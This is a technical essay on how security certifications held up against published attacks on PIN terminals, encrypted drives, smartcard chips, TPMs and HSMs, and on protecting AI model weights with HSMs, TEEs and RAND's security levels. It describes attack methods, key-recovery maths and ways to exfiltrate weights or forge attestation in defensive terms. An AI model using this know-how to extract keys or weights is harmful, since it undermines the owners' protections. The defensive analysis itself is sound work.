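### Bank PIN terminals

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) studied two of the most widely used card terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The researchers bought two of each online for under $20 apiece. At the time, British bank cards and terminals exchanged the PIN and card details unencrypted, so anyone who tapped the connection could make a copy of the card's magnetic strip and use it with the PIN in a cash machine that still accepted strips.

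Both terminals protected their own cryptographic keys fairly well. The Ingenico had switches to detect opening and a sensor mesh to detect drilling. But a rear compartment for optional expansion cards gave access to the circuit board, and a bent paperclip could reach the data line from there. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a 4 cm needle. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for a BBC programme and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

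Visa's approval rules required that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a PIN-stealing bug be detectable, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. Neither terminal met any of these four alternatives. The Ingenico had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation against a protection profile that specifically required resistance to PIN-tapping devices, so the evaluation missed an attack that the profile described.

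It is less clear that the Common Criteria scheme was to blame. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that was then the country's certification body, replied that the Ingenico terminal was only "evaluated" and not "certified", a distinction shopkeepers could hardly be expected to know. No certification body had supervised the evaluation. APACS, the banks' trade association, had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name.

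APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. Even if that was true, it doesn't explain how the terminals met a security requirement when their protection could be defeated with a paperclip.

The profile's requirement may have been unrealistic. Drimer and colleagues also described, but did not build, a thin circuit board that would sit in the card slot between the card and the reader and transmit the same data. It would bypass every tamper sensor, and they doubted that any compact, cheap terminal could prevent this attack. If they were right, a laboratory that applied the profile strictly would have had to fail every product.

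### Encrypted USB drives

In early 2010, the German security firm SySS published attacks on encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. The drives encrypted their contents with AES and had FIPS 140-2 validations at Level 2. SySS attacked the password check rather than the encryption. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was correct, sent the drive an unlocking message, which was the same whatever the password. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send this message even when the password was wrong, so anyone who had the drive could read it at once with an ordinary PC.

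NIST first responded that the fault appeared to lie in the software that authorised decryption, rather than in the validated module. If so, the attack was out of scope, and the validation was accurate for what it covered. One objection is that Level 2 requires a module to authenticate its operators, and a drive that opens for one fixed message does not usefully check who the operator is. Either the module's boundary left out the most important check, or the laboratory accepted a very weak check inside it.

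Kingston recalled the affected drives, and the other two companies issued software updates. The strength of the AES encryption was irrelevant because the drives would decrypt for anybody. This is why the boundary diagram in a security policy matters more to a buyer than the security level.

### ROCA

Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's RSA library built the two secret primes of each key from a formula. The formula allowed far too few possible primes. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues showed how to recognise the affected public keys and factor many of them. The flaw became known as ROCA.

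An attacker needs only the public key and no physical access to the card. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or up to about $40,000 of rented computing. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100.

On ENISA's current smartcard table, the attack on a 2,048-bit key scores about 25 points. Identification takes an expert (5) more than a month (5), with specialised equipment (3), the category that includes hundreds of linked PCs. With 2,000 rented cores, the calculation takes at most

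140 × 365 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 26 days,

so exploitation scores 6 for time, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for equipment. That is 6 points short of what AVA_VAN.5 requires. If identification needed experts from several fields, the total would still be only 27.

Patel (2026) notes in *SoK* that the evaluations of these chips claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The vulnerability analysis excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, but this flaw was in how one library generated RSA keys, not in RSA itself, so it is fairer to say that the laboratories missed it than that it was out of scope.

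The certificates also did little to help identify who was affected. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened in Estonia, whose identity cards used a vulnerable chip. An Austrian provider's incident memo went to all EU members on 20 June 2017, but it named two smartcard products and not the chip's manufacturer. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

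A search for certificates linked to the two named products would have missed the Estonian card, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. To find the card, someone had to work out that the products shared this library and then search for every certified chip that contained it.

### Leaks in other certified chips

In 2019, researchers published TPM-Fail, a set of attacks on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store keys for a computer and help it start securely. One target was an STMicroelectronics chip with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certification. The time the chip took to sign a message depended slightly on secret data, so an attacker running software on the same computer could time many signatures and work out the private key without opening the chip. TPM-Fail also recovered a key from Intel's firmware-based TPM in 4 to 20 minutes locally, and attacked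 a VPN server over a fast network in about five hours.

The evaluators of the STMicroelectronics chip missed a timing leak that could be measured through its normal interface, although the CEM lists timing among the side channels they should consider.

Minerva, a group of similar timing attacks from the same period, affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard. The card's certificate referred to the certificate of an Atmel cryptographic library. The library's security target stated that its "secure" elliptic-curve functions had side-channel protections and its "fast" ones did not. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card probably used the fast functions by mistake. The evaluators of the finished card did not catch this.

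In 2021 the French security company NinjaLab extracted a key from Google's Titan security key, a device for logging in to online accounts. The attack took about 10 hours of physical access and 6 hours of computation. The NXP chip inside would have been difficult to study directly, so the researchers used public certification reports to find smartcards with a closely related chip that they could control more freely.

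### An HSM attacked through its own commands

In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger Donjon, the security team of a cryptocurrency wallet maker, presented an attack on an HSM of a type used by banks and cloud providers. They used the manufacturer's development kit to run their own code inside a test device, then sent the device many malformed commands to find memory errors.

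An attacker could exploit some of the errors from the host computer without logging in. This let them take over the HSM, extract all its keys and administrator credentials, and use a flaw in the firmware signature check to install a backdoor that survived later updates. None of the physical protections prevented this, because the attack used the HSM's ordinary customer interface. The manufacturer released fixes.

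Campana and Bédrune withheld the manufacturer's name in their presentation, so the attack is hard to compare with a particular certificate. A module with these flaws could meet the FIPS 140 requirements as written, because nobody had published the flaws yet. Missing the same attack would be a serious failure in an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation under EN 419221-5, like that of the Luna K7.

### EUCLEAK

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5, a widely used security key, by measuring the electromagnetic signals of its Infineon chip. The weakness was in Infineon's software for ECDSA, a common digital signature method.

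To sign a message with hash *h*, the chip chooses a new secret number *k*, derives a value *r* from it and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where *d* is the private key and *N* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

The chip found *k*⁻¹ by repeated division, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had tried to hide this by first multiplying *k* by a random mask. But the mask was apparently only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of the about 4.3 billion possibilities.

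Roche first developed the attack on the Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smartcard with an Infineon chip similar to the YubiKey's. Anyone can load known keys onto the A22, whereas a YubiKey does not let its user choose or read the private key. Once the attack worked on the A22, Roche transferred it to the YubiKey.

The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expected more engineering work to reduce it to under an hour. If the account also has a password, the attacker needs that too. Roche still considered it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

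The vulnerable code had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years. Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in that time, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. The figures for the four chip families add up to 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports.

These were not 80 independent searches for the same flaw. Evaluators normally reuse earlier results, and many of the reports concern small variations of a chip. If every evaluation had started from scratch and taken the three person-months that ENISA expects for a new chip, the testing would have amounted to

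77 × 3 ÷ 12 ≈ 19 person-years.

The real figure must be much lower, and testers would have spent only part of it on this function. Even so, the evaluators had access to the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the algorithm from electromagnetic signals.

### Scoring EUCLEAK

Roche's description is detailed enough for a rough score on the smartcard table.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Assumption |
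|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 | More than a month to devise, slightly over a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert devises the attack, and a proficient person follows the script |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | Public information only |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten devices |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Specialised, like the electromagnetic measuring stations on ENISA's list |
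| Open samples | 2 | – | The Feitian card as a substitute for a special sample |
| **Subtotal** | **15** | **10** | |

The total is 25, which is 6 points too low for AVA_VAN.5. The 2 points for open samples come from the rule on sibling products. ENISA treats the sample as "restricted" if the substitute is on public sale but outsiders don't know that it can be used as a substitute.

The project ran from early 2022 to April 2024, with long pauses, and drew on both side-channel analysis and reverse engineering. A developer might therefore argue for more than four months of identification (6 points), multiple experts (7) and an expert for the exploitation as well (4). Those ratings would raise the total to 30, still one point short of the threshold.

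A strict certification body could instead rate the equipment as standard because of its price, give no points for the Feitian card and accept that repeating the attack takes less than a day. The total would then be 18, enough only for AVA_VAN.2.

On all three readings, the AVA_VAN.5 evaluations missed an attack they should have caught. The TPMs were certified at AVA_VAN.4, which requires at least 25 points. They would just pass on the central estimate, but would fail if the attack were rated one point lower.

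The score has probably fallen since publication. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group, a security company, reproduced the attack in late 2024 at a client's request. The Feitian card is now publicly known to work as a substitute, which removes 2 points. If an expert with Roche's report needs less than a month to adapt the attack to a similar device, the identification score drops by another 2. The total is then 21, enough for AVA_VAN.3.

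A secure element is supposed to protect its keys even when an attacker has it in hand, but CVSS rates a flaw as less severe if the attacker needs physical access. Partly for this reason, Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31724 · Yubico · Yubikey 5 Series+1* (2024) lists the flaw's CVSS severity as 4.2 out of 10, or "medium". The entry also lists a small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, among the affected products.

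Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working fix, which made the mask as long as *k*. Yubico had already switched to its own cryptographic software in May, but customers cannot update the firmware of existing YubiKeys. Infineon offered Roche a patched TPM for testing, but Roche declined because the fix would be hard to verify without the source code, and left the check to the certification laboratories.

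### How far one flawed chip can spread

A smartcard usually consists of a certified chip, an operating system and an application, and the later evaluations rely on the earlier ones. This avoids much repeated testing, but it passes mistakes on to the later evaluations. In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped these relationships for 5,394 certified products by searching their public documents for references to other certificates.

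About 62% of smartcards reused a component of another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. An Infineon chip with the ROCA-vulnerable library was the most relied-on product, and 77 other products depended on it directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most relied-on products affected 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates.

A reference does not prove that the product uses the vulnerable function. For example, large smartcard manufacturers often write their own cryptographic software for Infineon's chips, and EUCLEAK would not affect those cards. The researchers checked 245 references to widely used products by hand and found that 170 (69%) described a product that contained the whole component.

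The widely used components also tended to have higher assurance levels (rank correlation 0.23). Examining them most thoroughly makes sense, but it means that flaws missed at the highest levels do the most damage. When certificates build on one another, the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation for the oldest one every 18 months, but 23% of the German smartcard evaluations studied relied on an older certificate, compared with 1% of the Dutch ones. Some reassessments may not have been published, which would make the German figure too high.

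### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

The larger sec-certs study by Janovsky and colleagues covered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. The researchers automatically matched product names to the US National Vulnerability Database and found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%).

These percentages are too low to be read as failure rates. The method matched only 684 of the 5,356 products to entries in the database's product list, and 362 of those 684, about half, had a known vulnerability. The unmatched products may be secure, or may have no entry under a recognisable name. Wrong matches can raise the percentages, and a manual check of 100 matched certificates found that 89% of the matches were correct. Vulnerabilities in parts of a product that the certificate does not cover can also raise them.

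Buffer overflows were the most common of the 3,114 vulnerabilities, followed by poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information. Open-source projects have similar problems.

To find out whether stricter evaluation helps, the researchers calculated rank correlations between the level of each requirement and the vulnerabilities that appeared while the certificate was valid. A value of −1 would mean that a higher level always goes with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no such tendency.

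| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Configuration management (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw handling (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products certified at higher levels therefore tend to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The EAL had no statistically significant link with the number of flaws. AVA_VAN has a clearer link with severity than the EAL does, but a correlation of −0.34 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Configuration management, the tracking of versions and changes, correlates with severity just as strongly. This suggests that a higher grade may partly reflect a well-organised developer who would have made a better product anyway.

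The type of product could also explain some of the pattern. An operating system contains far more code than a signing device, connects to more things and attracts more researchers. The two also usually have different grades. Attacks that need physical access get lower CVSS scores, as EUCLEAK did, so flaws in security hardware can look mild even when they defeat the hardware's main purpose. The small positive figures for flaw handling may only mean that developers with a reporting procedure publish more of their flaws.

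The study's most serious gap is at the highest grades, where most products are smartcards and their chips. The researchers left smartcards out of these calculations because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the whole category, ROCA and the one in the Titan key. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether AVA_VAN.5 products have fewer flaws than AVA_VAN.4 products. It also gives no comparable figures for the FIPS 140 levels.

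### What can be said for the schemes

The famous breaks are a biased sample. Researchers choose targets that will attract attention, and they rarely publish attacks that fail. Roche mentions that the first attempts on the Infineon chip, against the main elliptic-curve calculation, failed. The protections there held, and if the project had ended at that point, probably nobody would have heard of it.

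But some of the bias makes the schemes look better than they are. More than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues believed that theirs was the first open evaluation of any. Merchants who helped them feared retaliation from their banks. Flaws that manufacturers fix quietly, or that criminals find first, may never appear in the public record. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to attack a random selection of certified products and similar uncertified ones with the same effort.

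Evaluation also removes flaws before a product goes on sale, so outsiders never see them. Patel, a former evaluator at a US laboratory, gives typical examples. A product claims to support twelve sets of encryption algorithms, but the evaluator finds nine. A device silently accepts an outdated protocol it should reject, or trusts a certificate chain that the evaluator deliberately broke. Trusting a broken chain could let an attacker impersonate a server, so finding that flaw benefits customers.

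How often this happens is unknown, because the laboratories' reports are confidential and Patel does not say how common it is. Sometimes the developer amends the security target instead of repairing the product, removing the claims that the product cannot meet. This makes the certificate accurate but does not make the product safer.

The schemes can also argue that a certificate covers only what its security target states. On this view, the problem with the USB drives was as much that people misread the certificates as that the testing was inadequate. The argument is weaker for ROCA and EUCLEAK, because the vulnerable functions were part of the evaluated products, which had been rated as resistant to strong attackers.

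A certificate also provides weaker assurance when developers adjust its scope to suit the result. In the 2024 study, Janovsky and colleagues found cases where a vendor responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw. This can be reasonable for a component that nobody can update. In an earlier example, a network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network, which excluded one of the main threats to such cameras.

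Maintenance reports, which cover small changes to a certified product, raise similar doubts. The larger sec-certs study examined 25 that were issued after a known vulnerability. One left the vulnerable feature in place and updated the guidance so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several declared vulnerabilities out of scope and gave their reasons only in a confidential document.

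Developers choose the laboratory that evaluates their product, and Drimer and colleagues argued that they will pick the one that charges least and asks the fewest awkward questions. GCHQ answered that certification bodies supervise each evaluation and so prevent laboratories from competing by lowering their standards. The Infineon chips test that claim because they went through the full process many times, whereas no certification body was involved with the PIN terminals. The Infineon case suggests a limit of the method more than a lax laboratory, since each evaluation lasts a few months and builds on the one before.

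Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to look for vulnerabilities as well. Products the public has to rely on would carry a mandatory reward for each one found, $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The rewards would give researchers a reason to examine products too obscure to make the news, and would discourage developers from claiming a higher level than they could defend.

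## Model weights compared with cryptographic keys

Attackers who broke certified products usually obtained a key, a secret of at most a few hundred bytes that its owner could replace. The weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes and must be available to many machines at once. Their owner cannot make a stolen copy useless. Certified products can therefore protect the weights in only some of the places they pass through in a data centre.

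| | Key in an HSM | Weights of a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes for a 256-bit key | Terabytes |
| Value of an inexact or partial copy | Usually none | Possibly high |
| Location during use | Inside the HSM | Unencrypted in the memory of many chips |
| Copies | The device and a few backups | Separate copies for training, research and serving customers |
| Staff | A few people manage the key, but cannot read it | Researchers and engineers often have full access |
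| After a theft | The owner revokes and replaces the key | The thief can keep using the copy |

The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorts defences against the theft of model weights into five security levels by the attackers each should stop: amateurs (SL1), professional opportunists (SL2), criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (SL4), and most top-priority operations by the most capable states (SL5). It considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

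### Size

Some leading models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, according to RAND. That is about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit key:

10¹² ÷ 32 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰.

Weights are far too large for an ordinary HSM, but their size also helps the defender, because a slow connection can keep them in. In one of RAND's examples, a server that stores the weights can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. A 256-bit key would get out in 0.3 seconds. A terabyte would take

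10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million hours ≈ 285 years.

The real margin is smaller, because a thief may not need an exact or complete copy. A model still performs decently if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, whereas a key with one wrong bit does not decrypt anything. Many models are also divided into parts called experts and use only some of them for each word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which would reduce the 285 years to about 28.

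The limit has to apply to everyone's output combined. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take out a terabyte in 20 months, or a 100-gigabyte compressed copy in two months. The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, while RAND's example of an overall limit, 1% of the weights' size per year, would allow only 10 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model.

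The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Much depends on the model's task, because a chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but some research produces far more data.

### Decryption during use

An HSM can sign a document without releasing the key because the whole calculation fits inside the device. A model answers a prompt by multiplying large tables of numbers by its weights, usually on accelerators (chips such as GPUs that specialise in these calculations). A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each needs two terabytes of fast memory for the weights alone, so operators spread it over several accelerators, and data travels along the connections between them.

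*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains that this calculation requires full access to the decrypted weights. In principle, homomorphic encryption removes this requirement by calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but in 2025 it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

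### Copies and staff access

RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, a public online service, and installation at another organisation. Each setting may need its own copy of the weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the weights are only as safe as the least protected one. In this respect they resemble a master key that every smartcard in a system shares.

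At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies inside the company's network, as long as each one meets the security requirements. From SL3 up, the company has to store the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy.

Staff access to model weights is harder to restrict than access to a cryptographic key. People can use a key without seeing it, but researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and engineers adjust them in training. Much of the popular software for this research and for debugging gives users full access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

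One way around this disagreement is to treat the weights more like a key in an HSM and give researchers an interface that lets them use the weights without reading them. The interface has to be very narrow. RAND points out that a caller could obtain all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one. The HSM that Ledger Donjon attacked had a similar weakness, since its ordinary commands could be used to extract what its enclosure protected.

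*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes stricter rules to defend against the most capable states. The weights would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Staff could not write and run code there interactively, because all code would first have to be tested and digitally signed. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the secure area at all times.

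Weights are still easier to contain than the ideas behind them, because a company can keep the weights in one place, while the ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A later RAND report extends the levels to these algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make better models possible.

### After a theft

The owner of a stolen signing key can revoke its certificate and issue a new key. Systems that check for revocation will then reject signatures made with the stolen key. Model weights can't be revoked this way, because a thief can run them on any suitable computers without anyone else's cooperation and without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

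Model weights are closer to encrypted data than to the key. A thief who copies an encrypted file and later obtains its key can decrypt the copy even if the owner has since switched to a new key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard even the theft of encrypted weights as a security problem, because the thief can store the file until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption.

Stealing the weights can also save the thief a great deal of money, because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites 2024 figures of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so one dollar pays for at least 150,000 words.

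A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it keeps its dangerous capabilities. The owner may therefore need to keep protecting the weights after withdrawing the model from sale.

### From encrypted storage to an answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that keeps the weights encrypted for as long as possible. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a server that even the operating system cannot read.

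1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key, which it can keep in an HSM.
3. A server loads the encrypted weights into a TEE.
4. The TEE sends the key service an attestation document, signed by the hardware, which identifies the code running inside and contains a new public key.
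5. The key service checks the document, decrypts the data key and returns it, encrypted with the new public key.
6. The TEE decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, over an encrypted link if the hardware supports one.
7. The accelerators keep the weights in their memory and use them to answer prompts.

Certified products can appear at several points along this route.

| Place | State of the weights | Product that may have a certificate |
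|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | HSM that guards the key |
| Connections between sites | Encrypted | Network encryptor |
| Server's TEE | Unencrypted | Software library that decrypts the weights |
| Accelerator | Unencrypted | Security processor that holds the chip's own keys |
| Staff logins | Not involved directly | Hardware security key |

The guidance document *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends the arrangement in the first row, with encrypted weights in storage and the keys in an HSM until someone needs them. This is sensible because a thief who takes only the storage disks gets nothing usable. But the HSM cannot protect the weights beyond that, because it must release either the data key or the decrypted weights. In both cases the decrypted weights end up outside the HSM's boundary, where its certificate does not cover them.

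An attacker may not need to break the HSM to get the weights. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attacker takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and changes the key service's policy to allow decryption. The HSM then decrypts the data key for the attacker as it would for anyone with permission. The HSM's FIPS 140 Level 3 or AVA_VAN.5 certificate would still be accurate, but the protection it certifies would not stop this attack.

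The owner can reduce this risk by running a key service on its own machines, but must then build the service securely and check attestation documents correctly. It can also keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

RAND goes further and requires that, at SL4, the TEE itself generate the key that encrypts the weights and that the key never leave the TEE. That removes the external key service as a target, but it also removes the HSM, the component with the most established certificates, so the weights' protection depends entirely on the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one may have to run continuously to avoid losing its keys.

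The size of the weights also complicates encryption. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message, so a terabyte of weights must be split into at least 15 parts. Software designed for short messages may not do this safely, even if it encrypts each part with a validated module.

The last row of the table matters because a thief can also pose as an employee. From SL2 upward, RAND requires hardware security keys for sensitive access and gives YubiKeys as an example. The EUCLEAK attack on the YubiKey 5, published a few months later, does not undermine this advice, because the thief would first need to obtain an employee's device.

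### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE that can prove which code it runs. It covers model weights from decryption until the model produces its answer, which an HSM cannot do. It is meant to stop someone who controls the server's operating system, such as a hacker or a dishonest cloud employee, from reading the weights.

The protection has to extend to the accelerators, and there are several ways to do this:

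- **A TEE in the accelerator only.** The weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the server merely forwards them. The server's processor then does not need a TEE.
- **TEEs in both the processor and the accelerator.** The processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE, encrypts them again and sends them to the accelerator.
- **A TEE in the processor only.** The hardware prevents other programs from using the accelerator, but the weights travel to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight".

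The first design gives an attacker the fewest places to look for unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to control access to their own memory, whatever the server's software does. They found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips did not meet this requirement, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the server's processor. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows that an accelerator can provide both without relying on one.

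Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A badly written program could leak the weights. The owner and the cloud provider therefore need to audit the source code and check that the running program matches it, which they can do by each compiling the code independently and comparing the results. If someone later finds a flaw, the key service has to stop accepting the old version, or an attacker could start that version and exploit the flaw.

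Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the server might combine several permitted operations to leak the weights, which auditing each operation individually would not prevent. The accelerator could refuse any unapproved sequence of operations, or developers could merge the operations into larger blocks and check those. Both ideas are less mature than TEEs themselves.

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, though GPU versions were not yet ready for production. A TEE is a weaker barrier than a good HSM in one respect, because it runs large, changing programs rather than a short list of fixed commands. It is still clearly better than leaving the weights readable to anyone who takes over the server.

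### Certificates for accelerators and security processors

Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) have the clearest certification record among security processors, although TPM-Fail broke a certified one. In some systems, a TPM measures the server's software at startup and signs the results for attestation. Its certificate covers the keys and measurements inside it, but not the server's memory or the accelerator.

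The same distinction applies to the security processor inside an accelerator, which checks the chip's firmware and stores the keys that identify the chip. A vendor can draw the module boundary around this processor alone. A FIPS 140 certificate would then be good evidence about those keys but not about the weights, which would be in the chip's main memory, outside the boundary.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite no FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate for any accelerator, and neither do Thiergart and colleagues. They rely mainly on the vendors' technical documents. For Amazon's Nitro System, which isolates programs on its cloud servers, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite NCC Group's review of Amazon's claim that its own operators cannot get access. A review like this can be very useful, but it does not produce a grade that buyers can compare with an HSM's.

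Buyers can look up a particular accelerator in the public certificate databases. NIST's *IUT List* names modules that laboratories are still testing for FIPS 140-3. Vendors of these modules may truthfully advertise that validation is under way, but the modules have not passed, so the list is not a reliable guide for buyers.

### Physical attacks on server memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much confidential computing depends on physical security. All three targeted the encrypted memory of Intel or AMD server processors and required someone to attach a device to the server's memory.

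| Attack | Equipment cost | Access | Affected TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Brief access to the inside of the server | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Access to the inside of the server | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Access to the inside of the server | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |

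Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and TEE.fail came from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside their products' threat models, and advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places.

This response is consistent with what the companies had promised. The European profile for HSMs like the Luna K7 makes a similar assumption about the HSM's surroundings. But an HSM at FIPS 140 Level 3 has tamper protection of its own, whereas a server's memory modules are designed for technicians to replace.

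WireTap and TEE.fail are particularly serious because they extracted attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE, and a key service that accepts every genuine processor might then send that computer the key to the weights. TEE.fail also used this method to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which relied on the processor's TEE. The attacker could extract the attestation key from a server bought for the purpose, without entering the AI company's data centre. A key service can block this attack by accepting only machines that the owner has registered individually.

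How much these attacks matter depends on who controls the building. A company that runs its own guarded data centre mainly faces dishonest staff and tampering before delivery. One that rents servers must also trust the cloud provider's guards. The risk is greatest when a company installs its model on a customer's premises, because a customer who wants the weights can take as long as necessary with the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such installations as a use of confidential computing, but a TEE whose threat model excludes physical attacks cannot keep the weights secret from a determined customer.

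RAND's SL4 measures require a TEE that withstands physical attacks, and RAND had already noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not. Thiergart and colleagues also require tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including its memory and compute cores, but let the organisation choose the mechanism based on its own risk assessment.

### Certification in RAND's security levels

RAND's summary of its five security levels refers to standards such as the US government's FedRAMP High requirements for cloud services, which appear at SL4, but not to the Common Criteria. FIPS 140 applies indirectly, because FedRAMP requires cryptography validated under it.

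The only explicit FIPS 140 requirement is at SL5. RAND recommends developing a new kind of HSM that holds the weights and not just their key. It would answer prompts and allow limited further training, but have no command for exporting the weights. The weights could then be used without leaving the device, which is the main advantage of keeping a key in an HSM. RAND knew of no such device, and a model would need many of them working together at high speed.

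According to RAND's e-book edition, the device's enclosure should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 has no Level 6, and its highest level, Level 4, is probably the closest match. RAND adds that conformance may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for advice.

### Certification in the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators and security experts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

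The draft sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as a minimum only for the network encryptors that protect traffic between sites. Each connection needs at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The devices may still use the same algorithm, and a weakness in it could defeat both.

These encryptors will rarely carry the weights, because the draft forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves and requires staff to move anything above the output limit on encrypted physical media. They mainly protect research code, results and other internal traffic, which can also be very valuable. The draft sets no FIPS 140 level for the media that would carry a whole model. For this and other uses of cryptography, it defers to existing frameworks, including CNSSI 1253, a US government instruction that calls for FIPS-validated cryptography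 in every component that supports it.

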